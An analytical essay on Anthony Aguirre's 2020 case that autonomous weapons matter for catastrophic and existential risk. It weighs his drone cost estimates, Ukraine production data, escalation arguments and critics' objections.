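# Anthony Aguirre's case that people concerned with existential risk should care about autonomous weapons

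## What Aguirre's post claims and which weapons it covers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners against these weapons have mostly appealed to humanitarian law and the ethics of letting a machine decide to kill. In November 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong. He argued that these weapons should also matter to people whose main worry is a global catastrophe, and that many of those people were giving the issue too little weight.

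Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI. He is now its president and chief executive, according to FLI's biography *Anthony Aguirre*. By 2020 FLI had campaigned against autonomous weapons for five years. In July 2015 it helped to organise an open letter whose first signatories included over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). In November 2017 FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released "Slaughterbots", a short film in which swarms of armed micro-drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks. Russell presented it in Geneva at an event alongside UN talks on these weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video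 to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). In July 2018 FLI launched a pledge neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Over 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals signed at the launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*).

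The issue had support among AI researchers, but Aguirre wrote the post because he and his colleagues had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement were sceptical. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can, and one wing of the movement concentrates on protecting humanity's long-term future. Aguirre admitted that he had never seen the sceptical case set out in detail or in writing.

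Aguirre gave three reasons for concern. Some autonomous weapons that attack people are weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a great many others with hardly any organisational support. Autonomous weapons of all types make armed conflicts, including nuclear war, more likely to start or grow. Governing these weapons would also give states practice, and a precedent, for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He put this argument first in the post because he thought it mattered most to FLI and his readers.

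### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and risk factors

The post's title refers to two quite different kinds of risk, catastrophic and existential. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord mentioned that one threshold in use is the death of at least 10% of all people alive. The Black Death may have reached that threshold. It killed about a third of Europe's people, but civilisation there did not collapse, and Ord does not think the plague threatened humanity's existence.

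An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as an event that destroys what humanity could achieve over the long term. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse humanity could never recover from or a dystopia it could never escape would also qualify.

A risk factor is a condition, such as international instability, that makes a catastrophe more likely without itself being one. The EA Forum's topic page *Existential risk factor* contrasts it with a security factor, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

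Aguirre's argument about weapons of mass destruction concerns catastrophic risk, but autonomous weapons fit that category only loosely. He calls them a "nascent catastrophic risk", yet the attack whose cost he estimates would kill 100,000 people, far short of Ord's threshold of a tenth of humanity, which was nearly 800 million people in 2020. He largely conceded this in the comments under the post, where he said that unless the weapons could replicate themselves, he expected them in the medium term to cause a global catastrophe mainly through escalation to nuclear war. It seems fair to read his argument as a claim about a very bad new weapon that might, with enough investment, become a catastrophic one.

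Aguirre's case therefore rests mostly on the argument about war, in which the weapons are a risk factor. He calls instability "a critical risk factor" for both global and existential catastrophes. A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but it is much less clear that it would be an existential one, and Ord guesses that humanity would survive it. Someone who cares only about existential risk therefore has to weight the argument by the chance that humanity never recovers.

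Only the precedent argument directly concerns existential risk. The danger in that argument is AGI, and an agreement on weapons would be a security factor, useful to the extent that it made a later agreement on AGI easier to reach.

One commenter qualified the discussion of stability, arguing that autonomous weapons would make some states more stable if they let autocrats stay in power without popular support. The commenter thought this could raise the odds of a lasting global totalitarian regime, which would probably itself be an existential catastrophe. Aguirre wrote in the post that the weapons could help states use violence against their own citizens, but that it was unclear whether this would make those states more or less stable.

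### Aguirre's classification

Aguirre's post covers any system that has both some form of AI and physical armaments. He excludes cyberweapons, including those that use AI, as an important but distinct issue. He also excludes military AI that only helps people make decisions, from strategy to target identification.

The second exclusion is broad enough to leave out a program that picks targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves them almost without looking. Much of Aguirre's later argument about speed and loss of control might also apply to such a program, but he does not make that case.

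He then sorts the remaining weapons by what they attack, starting with anti-personnel weapons, which attack people. He divides these into non-lethal weapons and lethal ones, in which he includes weapons that cause severe injury. The lethal ones worry him most. He thinks they are the only class that could become weapons of mass destruction, since they could be cheap, easy to transport and hard to detect. They could also select victims by ethnic group, language, clothing or face, which he expects would make it easier for killers to justify mass killing to themselves.

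Aguirre leaves non-lethal anti-personnel weapons out of the discussion, though his footnotes give an argument for them and one against. A robot need not defend itself, so it could absorb a lot of damage while restraining someone without seriously harming them. But if such robots worked too well, they would make it easy for an authoritarian government to subdue its population.

Force-on-force weapons attack an enemy's military hardware. Aguirre finds those that attack manned vehicles and installations "relatively less intrinsically concerning" because their targets are considerably more likely to be legitimate military ones, and using them on a massive scale would damage the other side's armed forces rather than a city. He adds that if these weapons prove very effective, armies may soon replace the manned targets with unmanned ones.

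That would enlarge his remaining class, autonomous weapons that attack other autonomous weapons. Some of these already exist, mainly as automated defences against missiles. He knows of nobody who worries about such defences on ships. But a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't dare attack each other because the other side could still destroy them in return. He also thinks that robots fighting robots would very probably leave the world worse off, despite the appeal of a war without human casualties.

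Aguirre's ranking of weapons by target suits his argument about mass destruction, in which anti-personnel weapons are plainly the worst. It suits his argument about war much less well. The danger he calls "probably most worrisome" is an open arms race in autonomous weapons of all types, and he explains it with a situation in which the weapons attack and defend against each other too fast for people to step in. His account of how a nuclear war might start therefore depends mainly on weapons other than the class he would prohibit first, and the post does not resolve this tension.

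The Future of Life Institute's own position had also shifted over the years. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which seems to cover an autonomous anti-tank missile as well as a slaughterbot (a small, cheap drone that finds and kills people, named after the film). In the press release for the 2018 pledge, Conn limited the term to weapons that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. She excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. It is still unclear whether her definition covers a missile that destroys a tank with its crew inside, whereas Aguirre's scheme gives such missiles their own category.

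### Hard cases

A ship's automatic missile defence is the easiest case to classify. It selects and attacks targets by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon, but its target is a missile with nobody aboard. Aguirre and Conn both exempt it. If the same gun fired on an aircraft with a crew, it would move into the class of weapons that attack manned vehicles. A ballistic missile shield also shoots down missiles, so the scheme puts it in the same class as the ship's defence, yet Aguirre regards the ship's defence as harmless and the shield as a possible threat to the nuclear balance. Classifying a weapon by its target shows who is likely to die if it works, but little about how a rival government will react to it.

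Aguirre concedes in a footnote that fitting a non-lethal robot with a gun might take only a small modification, since the same software would run on different hardware. A machine that can find, follow and restrain a particular person already does the difficult part. His division between lethal and non-lethal weapons is therefore a division between payloads, and a government with a large non-lethal fleet might need only to refit it to make it lethal. This makes it harder to justify leaving non-lethal weapons out of the discussion, at least for readers who worry about what governments might do at home.

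Swarms are the most difficult case. Aguirre writes in another footnote that they "will subvert existing weapons categories" because users might quickly repurpose small lethal drones for different kinds of target, and many drones could combine to attack something big. Twenty drones that together can disable an armoured vehicle could presumably also attack twenty people. If so, a military could buy a swarm as a force-on-force weapon and effectively own an anti-personnel weapon too.

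In a related comment, Michael Aird, who had just started work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked why Aguirre expected weapons built to attack military vehicles and installations to hit military targets with "considerably higher probability" than anti-personnel weapons would. Aird would have guessed that such weapons could attack civilian vehicles and installations just as effectively. He also wondered whether the difference Aguirre had in mind was more like 10% or more like double.

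Aguirre answered with an analogy to anti-tank weapons. They can be fired at people, but that is not their purpose, and he expected that most of those ever used are used against tanks. He did not quantify the difference.

This is a reasonable answer for the weapons it describes. An anti-tank missile is expensive and its warhead is far more powerful than needed to kill one person, so its owner has reasons of both cost and design to use it on tanks. The answer is weaker on Aird's question about civilian vehicles and buildings, because a missile that can destroy a tank can easily destroy a bus. It hardly helps with a swarm of small general-purpose drones, where neither cost nor design favours military targets. Aguirre says nearly as much in a footnote. The classification works better for large, specialised weapons than for the small, cheap, adaptable ones he fears most.

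### The opposition

Aguirre sorts the arguments against his concern into three kinds. The first is that autonomous weapons are a net good. The second is that they are inevitable, so there is little or nothing to do about them. The third is that they are somebody else's problem, and that effort and money would achieve more elsewhere.

Aguirre replies briefly to the three objections because he thinks the body of the post has already answered them. He answers the claim that autonomous weapons are a net good by citing the expected harm from a higher chance of nuclear war, and the claim that they are inevitable by pointing to past arms control agreements that succeeded. He answers those who would leave the issue to others by considering whether it is important, tractable and neglected, the tests that effective altruists commonly apply to a cause. He wrote that only a small number of nongovernmental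 organisations were working hard on the issue, that the public knew little about it, and that few if any arms manufacturers were yet making money from the weapons that a treaty might prohibit.

Two further objections appear only in Aguirre's footnotes. One is that a country which gives up autonomous weapons will lose to a country which does not. He dismisses this as a straw man, because a multilateral agreement binds every party to it. The other is that campaigning on this issue antagonises the US military and government and so reduces the campaigners' influence on other matters. He says he has heard this objection and considers it "more pernicious". He thinks it is badly mistaken. In his view, agreed limits would serve American security, and policymakers risk missing this because they hear too little from people who understand AI.

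A detailed sceptical case did exist on the same forum. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, published *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* in 2017, after Elon Musk and over 100 other experts had asked the UN for a ban. He told effective altruists to help develop standards of safety and ethics for military AI instead of spending effort on a ban. He disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, and said this had not changed his views.

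In 2019 Bogosian expanded the case into a long review of the risks and benefits, which remains the fullest statement of the sceptical side. He came to three main conclusions:

- Lethal autonomous weapons are more likely to be a good development than a bad one. He was uncertain enough to think neutrality defensible, but he held that effort spent on opposing their development was not justified.
- Anyone who still opposes them should work directly towards an international treaty, and should not stir up general hostility to the weapons in Western culture.
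- Concern should move away from accidents and moral dilemmas and towards the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, which he considered both more important and more neglected.

The first of these is the "net good" position, held with more doubt than Aguirre's label suggests. The second is closer to Aguirre's view than to outright opposition to arms control. The third fits none of Aguirre's three kinds, because it is the view that the campaigners have picked the wrong danger.

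Aguirre saw Bogosian's posts only after he had written his own, when a commenter pointed him to them. The forum's software lost his lengthy reply to one of them, so he wrote a short note instead, saying that he put more emphasis on weapons of mass destruction and on escalation into a war between great powers. He agreed with Bogosian that the goal was an international agreement rather than unilateral renunciation, but he thought that nobody would get such an agreement without first stigmatising the weapons. He did not mention in the note who would control the weapons domestically.

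## Whether small autonomous drones are weapons of mass destruction

People often use the term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre looks for a property that those weapons share and that a new weapon could also have. He proposes that a WMD lets one person directly kill many people with very little support from others. With guns, tanks and aircraft, he writes, the number of deaths grows roughly in proportion to the number of people doing the killing.

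A rifle clearly fails this test, since a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. A bomber carrying conventional bombs is a less clear case, because its small crew can kill hundreds of people but depends on mechanics, fuel and an airbase. Aguirre counts aircraft as conventional. A nerve agent passes the test, as does a germ that attacks only people with certain genetic markers, which is one of Aguirre's examples.

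In a footnote he uses such cases to reject three other criteria for a WMD. He argues that a WMD need not be very destructive, since chemical and biological weapons can kill people and leave everything else standing. Nor does it have to be indiscriminate, since he expects that people would still call the selective germ a WMD and might fear it more than an ordinary one. The third criterion, that the weapon kills in a way that offends human feeling, seems to him too unclear to apply.

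Aguirre's own criterion is also imprecise. He doesn't say how many deaths count as "many", so it might include a lorry, which one person can drive into a crowd to kill dozens without any organisation behind him. "Very little support" also has to refer to using the weapon, because it takes a state to build a nuclear bomb, which would otherwise not qualify. On that reading, whether drones meet the criterion depends on their autonomy. A hundred thousand piloted drones need many pilots, which makes them more like rifles, since each rifle needs someone to fire it. If the drones find their own targets, one person could in principle launch them all, although somebody would still have to manufacture and maintain them.

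### The cost estimate

Aguirre thinks that mass production could plausibly bring the price of a slaughterbot down to $100. He assumes that half of them fail, so that each death takes two drones, and he doubles the cost to allow for delivery:

cost per death = price × delivery factor ÷ success rate = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with a nuclear strike on central San Francisco, which would kill about 200,000 people by the estimate he cites. He estimates that a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. He concludes that the drones would be as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and deliver, and far cheaper to develop.

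All three inputs are guesses. The table shows what happens if they are ten times worse.

| Inputs | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's guesses | $400 | $40 million | 200,000 |
| Each drone costs $1,000 | $4,000 | $400 million | 200,000 |
| Only 5% succeed | $4,000 | $400 million | 2 million |
| Delivery multiplies the cost by 20 | $4,000 | $400 million | 200,000 |
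| All three | $400,000 | $40 billion | 2 million |

If one of the three guesses is badly wrong, the drones would be much worse value than a warhead but would still cost less than a nuclear programme started from scratch. If all three are that wrong, the economic case fails.

The cost given for nuclear weapons also looks too high. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, collected estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If a North Korean warhead killed as many people as in the San Francisco example, each death would cost between $90 and $265. Maas and colleagues judged that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing WMDs, "but not dramatically so", and that some states might still prefer them because they don't require fissile material.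 That seems about right. The estimate is a reasonable argument that swarms might tempt a state without nuclear weapons, but a weak argument that they would tempt a nuclear power.

### Selective killing

Aguirre sees two important differences between drones and other WMDs. Drones can attack some people and spare others, and they leave territory largely undamaged. Both differences could save lives. A fairly responsible government could attack only soldiers, or only the leaders of a violent group, and could program the weapons never to attack children or the wounded.

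Aguirre thinks the same differences make someone much more likely to use the drones. An attacker who wants land can keep whatever they don't destroy, and one who targets a particular group may feel fewer moral qualms.

Bogosian doubted in the comments that precision has this effect. He read the history of armed conflict as showing that states go to war over national interests, and that any extra willingness to fight is small compared with the harm precision prevents. Aguirre replied that precision was not his main reason. He said autonomous weapons would also be harder to trace and expose their users to less physical and financial risk, and he thought the American drone programme showed how much low risk matters.

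Aguirre and Bogosian were partly arguing about different things. Bogosian may well be right about wars between states. Aguirre's point about moral restraint fits the massacre of an ethnic or political group much better, because the killer wants to be selective and so has little use for a nuclear bomb. Maas and colleagues list internal repression and genocide among the under-explored cases.

### Whether anyone would build them, and whether they would get through

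Aguirre had argued about both questions before he wrote the post. In December 2017, a month after FLI released "Slaughterbots", Paul Scharre criticised the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. His think tank, CNAS, posted the essay as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). It opens by calling the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

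Scharre agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which shares his scepticism, quotes the four assumptions he disputed:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

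He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that a defence as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable WMDs. They called it wishful thinking, at best, to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Scharre closed the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He predicted larger and more autonomous drone attacks by non-state groups, citing a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, but he did not expect such groups to reach the scale of a WMD. Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible, and that their disagreement had as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering.

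Bogosian raised similar doubts in 2020, three years after the film. He did not think anyone was publicly developing such drones, which suggested to him that they were "not so easy or useful". Aguirre answered that the film was meant as a warning, and that a full-scale nuclear war hadn't happened either. He also pointed to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone. Maas and colleagues note that a 2021 UN report suggested a Kargu-2 had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. This shows that armies want small autonomous weapons, but it is weak evidence that anyone would build 200,000 drones to kill civilians.

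Bogosian also expected a swarm to kill far fewer people than its size suggests, because small drones have a short range, most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and warnings spread quickly. Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He thought it assumed that the weapons would improve little and that governments would protect every exposed place, and he added that the cost of such protection would itself be a heavy burden. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better drones should also imagine better defences.

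Neither side had much evidence in 2020. But even if shelter and defences cut the success rate from 50% to 5%, the cost formula implies that the attacker would need ten times as many drones, which many states could still afford.

Bogosian and Aguirre disagreed less about terrorists than it seemed. Bogosian argued that an order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines is far too large for a non-state group, and that it was unrealistic to expect a military to build them and then lose them. Aguirre agreed that smaller states making or buying the weapons posed a much greater risk of attacks with more than 1,000 casualties than terrorists did. He still expected some of the weapons to reach non-state groups, because manufacturers export drones to conflict zones and armed groups have obtained weapons from states before.

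### Civilian drones

A commenter on LessWrong objected that controls could delay the spread of such drones but not prevent it, though they thought the delay very worthwhile. They argued that university researchers, agricultural drone companies and Amazon were working on the same navigation problems as military contractors, and probably doing it better. The commenter wanted a high technological barrier between legal products and forbidden weapons but could not find one in the software, the airframe or the weapon, and concluded that at least organised crime would eventually be able to buy such drones.

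Aguirre conceded most of this. He expected drones to be harder to keep from determined people than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because drones have so many civilian uses. But he saw a huge difference between weapons built by amateurs, or by militaries in secret, and an open arms race among major powers. He wrote that no amateur would create a drone WMD, and he hoped national defences could keep up with a less determined effort.

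Russell had made much the same distinction. He told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that working prototypes were already possible and that the barrier was mass production, which inspectors might be able to detect. In a 2022 World Economic Forum article, he called for measures to stop non-state groups from repurposing civilian production.

This answers the objection well for WMDs, because it makes quantity the thing to control. It offers little protection against assassination, which may take only one drone. It also depends on mass production staying rare, but mass production has become routine since 2022.

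### The evidence from Ukraine

Maas and colleagues argued in 2022 that limited supply would hold swarms back. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that buyers worldwide would acquire only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, July 2026) put Ukraine's expected output for the year at 6 to 7 million small FPV (first-person-view) attack drones, which a pilot normally flies through an onboard camera. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна, late November) gave 8 to 9 million. President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine produces 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aims for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

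The headline figure in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) refers to deliveries to one procurement agency. These were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, so the rise was about 270% rather than 370%.

Even on the lowest of these estimates, Aguirre's 200,000 drones amount to less than two weeks of Ukraine's FPV production. Bogosian's point about industrial scale still holds for terrorists but no longer for a state at war.

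Prices have not fallen to $100. The drone in Chiu (2026), *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, cost $400. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who argues that drones are becoming a new class of WMD, gives $500 for a typical drone and about $500 more for a module that guides it through the last part of an attack. He also reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. With a price of $1,000 and a success rate of 25%, Aguirre's formula gives $8,000 per death, or $800 million for 100,000 deaths, which is twenty times Aguirre's own estimate. This figure is rough because these drones are built to destroy vehicles as well as kill soldiers, and they face a heavily defended front.

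Commanders cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War* say drones now cause up to 70 to 80 percent of the war's casualties. Most of these casualties provide little evidence about autonomy. Choussat writes that people still pilot most small drones directly and that AI takes over only for the final approach, because software cannot reliably tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon in Aguirre's sense.

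Ukrainian investigators, however, believe that Russia now lets AI choose the final target for some drones, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. In one case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. If the investigators are right, an autonomous weapon was involved in those deaths, but it was a single drone that missed its target. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting altogether.

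Defences have done better than the film suggested, at least at the front, where jamming, nets, guns and interceptor drones stop many attacks. Jamming, which has been the most important of these, cuts a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation. It fails against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and would fail against fully autonomous ones. Ukrainians have tested a spinning length of razor wire to cut the cables, which Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes as simple but not necessarily practical. Choussat doubts that any of these defences could cover a whole city. Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, but the success of jamming has also given both armies a strong reason to make their drones more autonomous.

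No mass autonomous attack on people seems to have happened so far, and Choussat, who takes the danger very seriously, still describes one as a future event. He says that most countries have little reason to build indiscriminate drones, because telling targets apart is useful in battle. He expects rogue states that want a deterrent to be the most interested. His argument also complicates Aguirre's, because he thinks indiscriminate drones are technically much closer than selective ones, while Aguirre expects selectivity to tempt people into using such weapons.

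### How large the catastrophe could be

Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. They concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause one in the near term, because of production limits, costs and the more destructive weapons that states already had. They cited two analysts, Zachary Kallenborn and Alexey Turchin. Kallenborn thought swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but probably not most other major nuclear weapons. Turchin thought swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under narrow conditions, including very cheap drones (he suggested less than $1 each), lagging defences and militaries that adopt swarms as a strategic weapon.

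Maas and colleagues' argument about production is weaker now than when they made it. On Aguirre's inputs, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, about four months of Ukraine's FPV output at the July estimate. Maas and colleagues did write that greater interest from states could rapidly change the industrial situation. Their other arguments have held up better. An attacker would still have to deliver the drones across several regions against improving defences, and a nuclear power would gain little by doing so.

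Aguirre replies that drones will keep getting cheaper and more effective, which nuclear weapons largely have not done. He argues that if states put even a fraction of their past nuclear spending into anti-personnel drones, the drones could become as large a threat as nuclear weapons. This is possible, but it is a forecast about what governments will fund. He was more cautious in a comment under the post, where he said he expected a global catastrophe mainly through nuclear war.

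Maas and colleagues also rate the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as significantly more dangerous than swarms. They note that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, and they describe six ways in which AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. Their assessment supports Aguirre's view of where the greatest danger lies, but only partly supports his focus on autonomous weapons, because some of the AI they discuss would be used in nuclear command systems and would not itself fire weapons.

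## Whether autonomous weapons make a great-power war more likely

Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe mainly by helping to start a nuclear war, so much of his case depends on whether they would make such a war more likely. His post gives four ways they might. They could make assassination and terrorism easier, make governments more willing to attack other states, upset the balance of military power, and let a small clash grow into a large one by accident.

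### Assassination, easier attacks and the military balance

Killing someone is technically difficult, the police may catch the killer, the victim may fight back, and most people have a strong aversion to killing. Aguirre thinks a programmable weapon weakens or removes all these usual obstacles. He therefore expects more assassinations and terrorist attacks, to which political systems react strongly and unpredictably. He puts the economic cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the trillions of dollars, in addition to the surveillance and conflict that followed.

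Bogosian doubted that autonomy makes drones much more useful for murder. He argued that a murderer would find it cheaper and more reliable to pilot the drone himself, and that self-targeting helps mainly against politicians whose guards jam radio signals. This seems right about ordinary murder, but most people whose deaths could start a war are protected by jammers.

Aguirre says the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries, and he thinks weapons that kill fewer bystanders would make it even less reluctant. Countries that now lack the technology for such strikes might start carrying them out too.

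Autonomous weapons could shift the balance of power. The major powers' lead rests on decades of technical advantage and enormous spending on training and equipment, but autonomous weapons improve as fast as software, so a rival could quickly erase much of that lead. If the weapons also favour the attacker, even a country that stays ahead might be unable to protect itself.

Aguirre says little about how a shift in the balance leads to war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, explains some of the steps using a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a country's prospects of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation recommends that the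 United States deter its rivals by using technology to improve its own chances of winning and to mobilise more cheaply. That may be sound advice for one country, but it is also a reason to join the arms race that Aguirre wants to prevent.

### Predictability and speed

Aguirre considers accidental escalation probably the most worrying of the four. He argues that an officer needs to know when an autonomous weapon will fire and at what. Predicting this is already a hard technical problem, because a battlefield can easily produce a situation unlike anything in the weapon's training data.

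Autonomous weapons are harder for their owner to predict when the enemy has them too. An enemy who can predict how a weapon will react can evade or trap it, so the owner wants it to behave unpredictably. A weapon that follows simple rules would be easier for its owner to understand but less effective in a fight than one that is free to improvise.

Both sides also compete on speed. Military planners describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and a side that waits for a person to approve each shot completes it more slowly. Aguirre concludes that the weapons would react to each other in ways nobody could foresee and too fast for anyone to stop. He thinks such a fight would be unlikely to calm down by itself, because the enemy could exploit any built-in restraint.

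In the LessWrong comments, Aguirre asked whether a system can be both predictable to its owner and hard for an adversary to exploit, or whether the two needs are in "hopeless tension". One commenter replied that understandable behaviour is what makes a system hard to exploit. In computer security, behaviour the designers did not expect is a bug, and very likely a way in for an attacker. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD therefore treat every crash as a security problem. Secure systems do use randomness, but only within narrow and well-understood limits, for example to choose a secret key.

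This is a good answer to the idea that owners must give up understanding their own weapons. Someone who knows exactly how an encryption program works still cannot guess the key, and a drone could likewise choose at random among ten approach routes that its owner had approved. But software designers have far more control over a program's surroundings than an army has over a battlefield. The reply also does not address the problem of speed, since two weapons that each follow well-understood rules can still react to each other and start a fight that neither owner wanted.

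*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which rival states guard their borders with millions of drones, and leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program stricter defence policies into them. One border violation then triggers an automatic response, which crosses another line and triggers the next. The leaders struggle to reverse the process, and trying makes them look weak at home. The escalation doesn't require any malfunction, but the scenario is invented and shows only that such a sequence is conceivable.

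NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which grows out of events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate action provokes the other side more than intended. Better testing should reduce accidental escalation, but it would do much less about inadvertent escalation because the weapons would be working as designed.

Even the sceptics accept some of this argument. Scharre, who rejected the idea that slaughterbots are weapons of mass destruction, concluded in his dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability through unintended lethal engagements. Bogosian also thought that escalation problems would get worse overall. But he thought fast reactions would make governments hesitate before launching a surprise attack, because they could not count on a slow human response.

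### The expected-deaths calculation

Aguirre then weighs the added nuclear risk against the soldiers whom autonomous weapons would spare. Suppose that a war would kill N soldiers, and that the probability of this or a related war leading to a nuclear war is Pn. The nuclear war would kill M people. Replacing the soldiers with machines spares all N of them but raises the probability to Py. The expected deaths are:

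with soldiers: N + Pn × M

with autonomous weapons: Py × M

net cost of autonomous weapons: (Py − Pn) × M − N

Aguirre originally gave the net cost as (Py − Pn)(M − N), and a commenter on the EA Forum corrected him. The correction makes almost no difference when the nuclear term is very large, but it matters in principle. Aguirre's version always shows a net cost if the weapons raise the risk at all and a nuclear war kills more people than the number of soldiers spared. Under the corrected formula, the soldiers' lives saved can outweigh the added risk even when both conditions hold.

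Aguirre assumes that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, and that the chance of such a war over the next few decades is 0.5% to 20%. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. In comments on the post, Bogosian estimates how many lives automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years.

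| Inputs | Deaths in a nuclear war | Chance of war, without and with the weapons | Extra expected deaths | Net cost after 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 billion | 0.5% and 0.55% | 500,000 | 150,000 lives saved |
| Middle | 4 billion | 10% and 11% | 40 million | about 39 million lives lost |
| Highest | 7 billion | 20% and 22% | 140 million | about 139 million lives lost |

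Bogosian suggested the middle inputs himself, to show that a reasonable estimate is closer to the bottom of Aguirre's range than the top. He acknowledged that the risk of nuclear escalation now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects, but he still thought a rise of a tenth was too pessimistic. With the middle inputs, the lives saved would outweigh the rise only if it were smaller than about one six-hundredth.

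Estimates of billions of deaths are open to challenge because they depend largely on famine after smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. Aird pointed out that experts have not reached a consensus on this "nuclear winter", and Bogosian added that a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities. If a war would kill 285 million people, the estimate for the countries targeted in the American war plan of 1962, and had a 1% chance of happening, raising that chance by a tenth would cause 285,000 expected deaths, fewer than the number of lives saved in Bogosian's estimate. If the chance were 10%, the same relative increase would cause 2.85 million, far more than that number. The result therefore depends as much on the probability of war as on the death toll, and the highest probability in Aguirre's range is forty times the lowest.

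More fundamentally, Aguirre assumes the rise in probability and does not derive it. If autonomous weapons lowered the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, the same formula with the middle inputs would give 40 million lives saved, which would be a strong argument for building them. The calculation does show that a small change in nuclear risk, in either direction, probably matters more than the soldiers spared. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on how governments behave when they have such weapons.

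### Whether sparing soldiers causes more wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons make such a war more likely because replacing soldiers with machines makes starting a war politically easier. Even if the weapons do not increase civilian casualties, they argue, this danger grows as the weapons improve, so better engineering cannot remove it. They expect more small conflicts between powers of similar strength, any of which might spread. A strong country that attacks a weak one would face less opposition at home. The weak country, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might then turn to terrorism and assassination, which would link two of Aguirre's four dangers. These claims are plausible but rest on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

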